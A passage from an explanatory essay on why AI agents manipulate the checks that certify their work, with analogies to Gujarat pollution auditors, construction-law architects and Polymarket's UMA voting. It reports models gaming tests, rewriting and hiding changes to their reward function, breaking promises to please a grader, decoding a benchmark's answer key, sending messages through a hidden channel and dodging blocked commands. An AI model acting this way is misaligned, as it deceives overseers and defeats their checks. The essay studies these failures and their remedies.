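The attack had more effect on spectators. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally from people who had followed a link to its post instead of reading his account or the full discussion. He thinks a similar attack could already work on the right person. That is probably true, given the pressure ICLR's reviewers felt after threats from people.

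## Is the fault in the goal, the certifier or the agent's motives?

The ExploitGym incident has at least three explanations. Roughly a third of the tasks were impossible, which suggests that the goal was badly set. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, which suggests that the certifier was weak. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to make a calculated flag look legitimate, which suggests that they wanted to pass regardless of what the test was meant to measure. Each explanation calls for a different fix. If the sales agent lies to the director, the firm can rewrite the goal, require a more careful signatory or stop using that agent, but some of these may not help.

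### Writing a better goal

Introductions to AI risk often include a game in which one player proposes a goal for a very powerful AI, such as making paperclips, and the other thinks of a way for the AI to meet it to the letter while killing everyone. The proposer adds a constraint, the opponent gets round it, and after a few rounds they conclude that no wording is safe. *Chaining the evil genie* (titotal, 2022) argues that they stop too early. If one constraint lowers the AI's chance of taking over from 99% to 90% and another lowers it to 80%, the players are debugging the goal and should carry on. The constraints only have to make the disastrous plan less attractive than doing the job, even if it remains possible.

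Some simple constraints help a lot. A *bounded* goal gives no further reward once the AI has reached it, so an AI that runs a paperclip factory and has to make exactly one paperclip has no reason to conquer anything. A time limit of a year rules out decades of secret preparation. In the essay's full version, the goal is to make at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing any death or shortening any group's lives by more than ten years.

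One commenter objected that an AI restricted to small goals and short deadlines can't do large, long-term work. Another pointed out that constraints aren't independent. If a red brick wall has a 50% chance of holding, adding a blue brick wall behind it doesn't raise the chance to 75%, because whatever gets through red bricks gets through blue ones. The reply was that some constraints don't depend on the defender's ingenuity, since no army could conquer medieval France in one second.

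That reply is fair for world conquest, where the honest route is far easier than the criminal one. It helps much less with certificates. The goal "Contract signed by 30 June" is already bounded and has a deadline, but the agent at the difficult hospital still does better by lying, because lying is easier. Constraints also need something to enforce them. In the essay, titotal concedes that an AI whose time limit depends on a computer's clock might hack the clock. If the firm adds "without making false statements" to the goal, somebody has to notice the false statements, and the agent then has a second certifier to get past.

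*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) explains why gaps would remain however long the drafting went on. Economists call an enforceable agreement that covers every action in every circumstance a *complete contingent contract*. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything and drafting is expensive. Often the parties also leave out a term because no court could check it at a reasonable cost, or because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart for each of these reasons in the design of rewards for AI. The difficulty of checking a term matters most for certificates, because it is why the payroll firm's goal is to get a signature rather than to satisfy the hospital.

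Contracts between people work anyway because law and custom supply *implied terms*. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later a vase stands in its path. The robot's reward counts only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract pays per box and doesn't mention vases will walk round it, because the worker expects a pay deduction, a bad reputation or guilt for breaking an implied term.

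Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want an AI that can predict which actions the people around it would condemn and that counts the condemnation against those actions. They think loading a community's norms into the robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because norms depend too much on context. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, a broken vase may not matter, unless the vase is sacred to those patients.

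Language models can now do much of the predicting, but they may not give weight to what they predict. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 test in which METR varied the instructions for one task. Under the original instructions, the model cheated 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95%. Telling the model that its work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease lowered the rate to 70%, as did asking it not to reward hack.

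These differences may be noise, but a gap in the wording can't explain cheating by a model that has just read an instruction not to cheat. Better wording does work on some models. All six models in the sales experiment by Zaman and colleagues obeyed an outright ban on manipulation. A clear rule is easy to write and worth including, but its effect depends on how the agent responds to rules.

### Finding a better certifier

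The argument for blaming the certifier is that training on verdicts reinforces whatever behavior earns favorable ones. If the certifier can tell good work from bad, the agent learns to do good work. Zhou's answer key had that effect on the arithmetic model, whose verdicts stopped drifting from the truth. The simulated robot hand had a clear goal and no meaningful motives, so the natural remedy was to give the raters a better view.

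On this view, a certifier is weak only relative to the agent it judges, so you might expect more capable agents to cheat more under the same check. Rogero reports mixed results. A study by Cursor, a coding-tool company, found that more capable models generally did cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models, while another benchmark, SpecBench, found the opposite. These results don't refute the view, since greater capability also makes honest work easier. But if the trend differs between developers, something besides capability must matter, probably how each company trains its models.

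### Playing the training game

The third explanation is that the agent is trying to get the certifier's verdict and cares little about the result. *Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) illustrates this with an invented company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma trains Alex on a huge variety of tasks and rewards it according to human feedback and other measures of performance. Alex learns to plan well, and it comes to understand that it is a model in training and how its human raters think. The raters make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Training therefore pushes Alex towards what Cotra calls "playing the training game", appearing safe and helpful at all times while misleading the raters whenever that earns more reward.

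Once Alex works in the outside world, the ways Cotra lists for it to earn reward include altering records and threatening the people who give the reward, and the sales agent could try both. If Magma catches and penalises an attempt to seize control, Alex is likely to become more patient. The story doesn't require Alex to value reward for its own sake, because a model with some other aim would also have reason to please its raters while they controlled it. Cotra was forecasting what happens if companies race ahead with only the obvious precautions, not predicting that they will.

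A few days later, Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that aim at reward.

Reward strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it. When you eat pizza with friends, the pleasure strengthens thoughts such as "the shop is nearby", and few of those thoughts are about pleasure. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI is thinking about rubbish when the reward comes, so it becomes an agent that puts rubbish away. It may later discover the button, but no reward has strengthened the thought of pressing it.

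Those who share Cotra's view can reply that training selects for models that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as rubbish ending up in bins.

In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner points out that nearly all known cases of models cheating are unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, rather than attempts to get at the reward signal itself. Turner also withdraws one of the 2022 arguments, which assumed that an AI wouldn't know about reward early in training. A language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner now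 gives reward-driven AI a higher probability than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it.

A commenter on that essay suggested that models like o3 want to "solve the task", but that what they treat as the task is closer to what training rewarded than to what people meant, so tampering with the test code can count as solving it. This middle position seems about right for certificates. The sales agent could manipulate its certifier without caring about reward if "win the customer" has come to mean "get the contract marked as signed".

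Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, lists other possibilities. A trained AI might pursue its written instructions, what its developers meant by them, a distorted version of either, its reward, or something that happened to correlate with reward in training. It might also pursue different aims in different settings. These aims often lead to the same behaviour, so watching a well-behaved model won't show which one it has.

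### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell these aims apart, researchers need a case where the grader rewards one thing and everybody else wants another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) creates such cases by changing a model's beliefs. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition covers both a model that values approval in itself and one that wants it for some further purpose, so it leaves Turner's narrower question open.

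The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the preferences. The styles differed only in matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. No document showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the model couldn't imitate one. The researchers put the preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved a prompt or recognised it as a test.

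Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite, written $\neg f$. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Changing only the grader's preference wouldn't be enough, because a model that wanted to please users might assume they share that preference. For averages, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, since a rate already near 0% or 100% can't change much in that direction.

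The method mostly gave the right answer on models the researchers had trained to please a particular party, but it did poorly on the one trained to please users. They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew over the run. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law.

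In a more serious test than the one on quotation marks, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished.

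| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one late transcript, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader only runs tests, made the promise and then broke it. The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, but the pattern also appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed by falsifying reports to a regulator.

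This is the best available evidence that training can make a model serve its certifier at the expense of the people the certifier works for. It comes from one training run, on mostly short tasks, and the released version of o3 had safety training that these snapshots lacked. The invented documents may also have had side effects. Both sets made the early snapshot more honest, probably because they mentioned honesty so often.

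### Where the motive may come from

Two years earlier, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) had tested whether small tricks lead to larger ones. Researchers trained a model through stages that each rewarded some form of cheating, from echoing users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave the model access it had never had in training, to part of its own code, including the function that set its reward. It rewrote the function in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of those. A model that had skipped the earlier stages made no attempt in 100,000 trials.

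Training away the flattery substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. The set-up was artificial, since the researchers rewarded dishonesty on purpose and told the model that it was in training. Anthropic took the result as the first demonstration that tampering can develop from milder tricks, while Turner cites the rarity of the tampering as evidence that models don't pursue the reward itself.

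In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, a study of training much closer to the kind used for real models. According to Rogero's summary, a model that learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Ordinary RLHF later removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

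A counterintuitive remedy, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. Developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, then remove that instruction when people use the model. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), this reduced the emergent misalignment in Anthropic's training by 75% to 90%.

Inoculation changes only the instructions, giving the model permission to take the shortcut. The same faulty programs still pass the same tests, so if a weak certifier were the whole problem, the change shouldn't matter. But a model that takes the shortcut without permission is practising disobedience, which training could plausibly generalise, whereas a model with permission is following instructions.

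Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest a more mechanical explanation. An instruction to misbehave already makes the model misbehave, so training has less left to change, and the little that it does change may take effect only when the instruction is present. That would make the cure incomplete, and later experiments found gaps:

- **The behaviour can come back.** Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they restored that exact instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a separate experiment with insecure code, even a harmless instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking" brought some of the misbehaviour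 back.
- **Developers have to know the shortcut in advance.** A second 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, notes that they can't write the instruction otherwise. It also found that the protection may weaken with longer training, and that an inoculated model cheated more than an ordinary one when told to.
- **Good behaviour can also become conditional.** *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed instruction can tie wanted habits to itself along with unwanted ones.

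Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale fine-tuning, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs and reasoning. In the fine-tuning experiments, training on the model's own outputs and training on reasoning each tended to reduce the problem, but neither removed it.

### When the certifier gets stronger

The three explanations predict different results when somebody improves the certifier and leaves the rest alone.

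| Where the fault lies | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The goal | Little changes, because the certifier checks the same wrong condition more carefully |
| The certifier | Manipulation falls and honest work replaces it |
| The agent's motives | Manipulation falls where the agent expects a check and continues wherever it doesn't |

The first row has little support as a general account. Rogero finds broad agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces reward hacking. The goal can still be at fault in particular cases, such as impossible tasks.

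Choosing between the other two rows is harder. When the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain commands that let agents find answers on the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried other commands. On the BrowseComp benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key. It found and decoded the key twice, and failed in 16 other runs. OpenAI's agents passed messages through an internal software system for over two months before a crash in early July 2026 revealed this. The company patched the holes, but within days the agents found another way to use the system.

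Agents that move on to the next gap after one is closed fit the prediction about motives, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because an agent that simply wants to finish its task would do the same.

The promise experiment is more informative because it changed the model's belief about the grader while keeping the task the same. A late o3 snapshot that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early one. Anyone who tested the model only with an honesty check would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. But the same late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded only finishing. So a stronger certifier does improve behaviour, but for models with a lot of this training, the improvement may be limited to what the model believes is checked. That favours the third row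 for such models and the second row for simple systems like the robot hand.

The two explanations also overlap, because a weak certifier in training can create the motive. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how closely each model followed the grader's preferences in coding style, which were unrelated to editing tests. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. Repairing the tests afterwards would stop the edits, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the habit of considering the grader's preferences.

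## How do auditing, contract law and betting markets protect their certifiers?

Human certifiers also learn to consider other people's preferences. An auditor who hopes to work for the same client next year has a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. This problem is much older than AI development, and economists, courts and betting companies have tried quite different ways of dealing with it.

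### The price of an honest inspector

The standard economic model comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A *principal* owns a project, an *agent* does the work, and a *supervisor* watches the agent and reports to the principal. The agent knows something the principal would like to know, such as how easy the work is. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of this and can hide it, but can't fabricate it. The agent may therefore offer the supervisor money to hide the proof, and Tirole assumes that the two will keep this bargain although no court would enforce it.

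Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm needs foundations dug, and the ground is equally likely to be soft or rocky. Digging costs the contractor 60 in soft ground and 100 in rocky ground, and only the contractor knows which it is. The firm needs its foundations either way, so it pays 100, and the contractor makes an extra 40 when the ground is soft. The firm then hires an inspector, who finds proof three times out of four when the ground is soft. When the inspector finds proof, the firm pays only 60.

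An honest inspector saves the firm 40 on three jobs out of eight, or 15 per job on average. But the contractor would pay up to 40 to have the proof buried. A bribe usually loses some value on the way, since somebody has to disguise it, so say that 40 from the contractor is worth 30 to the inspector. The firm must then offer the inspector at least 30 for each proof, and its average saving drops from 15 to 3.75. If bribes kept their full value, the reward would have to be 40, and hiring the inspector would save nothing. In general, the inspector stays honest if

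$$r \ge k\Delta,$$

where $r$ is the reward for reporting, $\Delta$ is what the agent gains from silence, and $k$ is the fraction of a bribe's value that reaches the supervisor.

Tirole showed that the principal can do no better than to offer contracts under which no bribe is worth paying. A firm that offers such contracts will never see a bribe, but it pays 11.25 per job in rewards to prevent one. So an absence of scandals is poor evidence that a certifier faces no temptation.

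The firm can also reduce what the contractor gains from the inspector's silence. For example, it could order only half the foundations unless the inspector proves that the ground is soft. Half the work costs 30 or 50, so the contractor gains at most 20 by hiding soft ground and the reward can fall to 15, but the firm often ends up with half a building. In later work on regulators, Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont found a similar trade-off. If an industry might capture its regulator, the regulator should give companies weaker incentives to cut costs, because they then have less profit to protect.

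The firm can also check the inspector. Suppose a second inspector re-examines one in five silent reports and always finds buried proof. If caught, the first inspector loses 80 in fines and future work. Burying the proof then has an expected cost of 16, so a reward of 14 is enough, and the firm saves 9.75 per job before paying for the checks. This works only if the contractor can't also bribe the second inspector.

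The assumption that nobody can forge proof matters because an inspector who could fake a soil sample would earn the reward on rocky ground too, at the contractor's expense. Tirole argued that when nobody can verify a supervisor's reports, the principal can't use them.

### Auditors whom the polluters paid

Factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat could invent pollution readings. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to send the regulator a yearly audit by a firm that the plant itself chose and paid. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who cheated. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

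*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system, conducted with the regulator. The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. It kept 240 under the old rules and moved 233 to new ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Technicians from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

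Near the end of the trial, the technicians also visited a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The technicians found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Many auditors seem to have written down a safe number without measuring anything, which also hid how clean the cleanest plants were.

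Under the old rules, 29% of the auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread), presumably because managers expected the regulator to receive accurate readings.

In the trial's second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them, so the trial didn't work only by attracting more honest auditors. The higher fee can't fully explain the result either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making up the figures, while the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the old price. An auditor thinking only of that year's profit would,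 on average, have done better to take the larger fee and keep making up figures. The rechecks and the possible loss of future work probably made the difference.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so no one can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had some effect. The researchers also argue that the reforms depend on one another, because a plant could undo a flat fee with a side payment if there were no rechecks, and auditors could still attract customers by being known as lenient if they weren't randomly assigned.

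The reform had gaps. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of dust readings just below the limit, while the technicians found 14% there. About 30% of plants under each set of rules sent in no audit, which is a simple way to avoid a bad verdict. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly just for that day.

The fall in pollution is also less certain than the fall in false reports. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated fall in pollution, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were real. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. It sent closure notices or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the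 limit, but in under 10% of its actions against plants only slightly over it.

### An architect who obeyed the owners

Building contracts commonly make payment depend on a certificate from an architect or engineer, whom the owner usually picks and pays. The builder accepts this because under English law the architect is expected to certify fairly between the two sides.

*Hickman and Co v Roberts* (1913) is the leading case on architects who fail to certify independently. The builder needed the architect's certificate to collect payment, and the contract made the architect's decisions final. The owners told the architect to hold back the certificate, and he did. He wrote to the builder that he couldn't issue one against his clients' instructions, whatever he privately thought. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the owners couldn't use the certificate clauses as a defence,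 so the builder could recover the money without relying on the architect's decision. It was enough that the architect had let the owners influence his judgement, and the builder didn't have to prove a bribe.

The owners in that case wanted a refusal, whereas the manufacturer in *Panama and South Pacific Telegraph Co v India Rubber, Gutta Percha and Telegraph Works Co* (1875) wanted approval. A telegraph company had ordered an undersea cable and was to pay in instalments as its own engineer certified the work. The manufacturer secretly gave that engineer a subcontract to lay the cable, so his certificates released money from which he would be paid. The court let the telegraph company undo the whole contract and recover its money without having to show that any particular certificate was wrong. The same principle would help the hospital if its finance director had signed in return for the paid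 speaking slot, because the hospital was entitled to a director without a secret interest in the deal.

These remedies suit the offence because they take away whatever the manipulation was meant to win, but they depend on somebody finding out. The builder in *Hickman* had the architect's own letter as evidence. An architect who slightly undervalues the work in the hope of another commission writes no such letter, and the builder may never be sure whether the low valuation was just honest caution.

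Liability for mistakes can make this worse. In *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974), an architect had certified defective work, the owner paid for it, and the builder then became insolvent. The House of Lords held that the owner could sue the architect for negligence. But in *Pacific Associates v Baxter* (1988), a contractor could not sue an engineer for allegedly rejecting its claims wrongly. The contract provided for arbitration and disclaimed the engineer's liability. A certifier who may have to pay for approving too much, but not for approving too little, has a financial reason to favour the owner even if nobody asks them to.

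The builder's main protection is a quick second opinion. A 1996 British statute lets either party to most construction contracts take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The decision binds both sides until a court or arbitrator decides otherwise. The parties can agree on the adjudicator or have a professional body nominate one, so the owner can't choose alone. But a dispute costs money, so a builder owed a small sum may sensibly accept an unfair certificate.

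### A minerals deal that nobody had signed

Polymarket is a betting site where people trade shares in the answers to questions. A share in the right answer pays a dollar and a share in the wrong one pays nothing. One market was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the price of "yes" implied a 9% chance on 24 March and had reached 100% by the next day, when the $7 million market settled as "yes". No agreement existed at the time. Ukraine and the United States signed one on 30 April, a month after the market's deadline.

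Polymarket didn't make that decision itself. Anyone can propose an answer by depositing $750, and anyone else can challenge it. Disputes go to UMA, a separate organisation whose cryptocurrency holders vote on the answer, with more tokens giving more votes. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reported an allegation that one holder had used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the vote.

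A quarter of the votes isn't enough to win, so many others must have voted the same way. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) explain why they might in *SoK*, a review of how such markets work. UMA penalises voters who end up in the minority, so each voter tries to guess how the rest will vote. The truth is usually the obvious guess. But if a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer early on, honest voters may expect to lose and vote for it too. The review gives the minerals market as an example.

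The voters may also have had an innocent reason. Ukraine had accepted a draft in late February, before a planned signing collapsed, and someone could read "agree" as covering that. Polymarket said the market had settled too soon, but denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds. UMA's foundation has said it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation. The allegation about the three wallets therefore doesn't establish why the voters chose the answer they did, although that answer is hard to defend.

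The wider voting records make the arrangement look fragile. When Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark wrote, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 controlled over 65%, enough to pass a decision. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, which carries a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. Over the past year, at least one voter had money on the result in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. Having a stake doesn't prove that anyone voted dishonestly, and Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote, but those are the contracts that need a certifier.

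UMA compares each voter with the other voters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a voter would lose $100 for ending up in the minority but has $20,000 bet on the wrong answer. The penalty is far too small to keep that voter honest, and if enough others also vote for the wrong answer, it falls on the people who told the truth. Gujarat's accuracy pay worked better because it checked each auditor against a technician's measurement.

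*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) compared UMA's votes with the decisions of language models. It identified 558 disputed Polymarket events with about $972 million in total trading, and asked five models to decide 259 that had since settled, using only information from before each vote. The best model agreed with UMA 89.6% of the time. This suggests that most votes gave the answer a reasonable outsider would have given, but it can't show whether UMA or the model was right when they disagreed. Some disputes have no clear answer. For example, traders put more than $200 million into a market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and could not agree whether his dark jacket and trousers counted.

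Polymarket could decide disputes itself, as its competitor Kalshi does. Unlike a bookmaker, the operator of such a market has little reason to prefer either answer, since the losers' money pays the winners. The company would therefore be a more neutral certifier than voters who can bet, but this would concentrate the decision in one place. Traders are also turning to the courts. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit in July alleging that Polymarket's way of settling questions is open to manipulation.

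### Who picks, pays and checks

| Certifier | Who picks the certifier | Who pays | Who checks the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, seldom |
| Gujarat auditor, new rules | A lottery | A central fund | Independent technicians, one reading in five |
| Architect | Usually the owner | Usually the owner | Adjudicators and courts, if somebody complains |
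| UMA voter | Anyone who buys tokens joins the vote | UMA, and sometimes the voter's own bet | The other voters |

Gujarat is the only case where the reform changed all three columns, and the only one tested in a randomised trial. Conditions there were also favourable. In the first year, 42 audit firms were doing roughly interchangeable work that took a few days per plant, so little was lost by assigning them by lottery. Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor may need a long time to learn a client's books, which makes frequent reassignment expensive. Replacing a building's architect halfway through would be worse. Construction law lets the owner hire and pay the architect, and compensates with a later check by someone the owner didn't choose.

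Each of these checks depends on another certifier. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the technicians could eventually start colluding with the auditors, and their trial lasted only two years. The chain can stop at a checker who has little to gain from a wrong verdict, or at a measurement that anyone with the right equipment can easily repeat. Smoke can be measured this way, and so can some aspects of brickwork quality, but whether a jacket and trousers make a suit can't.

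In Tirole's model, the reward for honesty has to grow with what the agent gains from a false report. Construction law roughly meets this condition, because a party that corrupts the certifier can lose the benefit of the certificate or the whole contract, and it has more to lose on a bigger contract. But UMA's penalty depends on how many tokens a voter has staked, so a voter risks the same amount on a $7 million question as on a $7,000 one.

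## Which changes to AI training and evaluation reduce it?

The Gujarat reform worked partly because a plant could no longer choose or pay the person who judged it. AI developers can also reduce an agent's influence over the verdicts on its work. Where they can't, they can make the certifier harder to fool.

### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts and then learns from feedback on that action. If the action also corrupts the feedback, the agent learns that the action was good. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) separates the action taken from the action evaluated. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks its supervisor to evaluate the other, and learns only from that evaluation.

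Suppose, with invented figures, that a supervisor rates an honest offer 5 and a bribe 2, but that bribing the supervisor adds 10 to the next rating, whichever action is being rated. An agent rated on what it has just done gets 5 for honesty and 12 for bribery. Now suppose the agent bribes the supervisor 20% of the time but asks for a rating of a separately chosen action. Its average rating is 7 when it asks about an honest offer and 4 when it asks about a bribe. Bribery raises both averages by 2, so the agent learns that honesty is better.

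The proof is short. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about in state $s$, $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's true approval, and $c$ the amount that the action actually taken adds to the feedback. The term $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the change to the policy that would make $k$ more likely. Because $k$ doesn't depend on the action taken, the average update splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)].$$

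The last factor is always zero, so the corruption drops out.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the score the agent receives as feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
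| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from learning from approval, before the two actions were separated. Approval is a judgement of an action's overall value, so an agent that learns from it can ignore later rewards and gains nothing by setting up chances to tamper. The agent still tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, and separating the two actions removed most of this remaining tampering.

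The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating equally, which is false if a bribed supervisor comes to favor bribes in particular. Uesato and colleagues accept that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. They also assume that approval is accurate. In the experiment, a network trained on the true scores gave the approval instead of people. A human supervisor who wrongly believes that the payroll software handles night shifts will approve an email that promises it.

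### A goal from a world without the agent

Armstrong and colleagues wanted similar independence for agents that learn their goal while pursuing it, like the child who asks a parent about careers. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that goal, but if it is told to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. Their solution is to have the agent pursue the goal that somebody *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that about what would otherwise have been there.

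Formally, the designers pick a default policy $\pi$. The goal in each possible world $\mu$ is then whatever the learning process $\rho$ would have produced if the agent had followed that default:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the grid with the money and the stethoscope, the default was to walk to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would say. When the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father because he stood nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but earned 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer. The counterfactual agent walked to the mother and earned 5.0.

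The mother's answer counts as correct here only because the designers chose a default that leads to her, so the difficulty now lies in choosing the default. The method also has a serious drawback. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a firm that wants to protect its agent's goal from the agent has to settle a great deal in advance and give up some of its freedom to correct mistakes.

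### Rewarding a step before anyone knows how it turned out

Some manipulation takes several steps. The sales agent might suggest in March that the careless deputy take over software purchases, then send the deputy the contract in June. When the deputy signs, ordinary training also reinforces the March suggestion, even if nobody at the firm understood its purpose.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to stop that credit from flowing backwards. (The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.) An ordinary agent learns to choose each action for the sum of its current and future rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

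$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes the estimate without seeing the result. The March suggestion therefore earns a reward only if the overseer can see why it is a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on language models and in a toy grid world, and gave both kinds of agent the same feedback.

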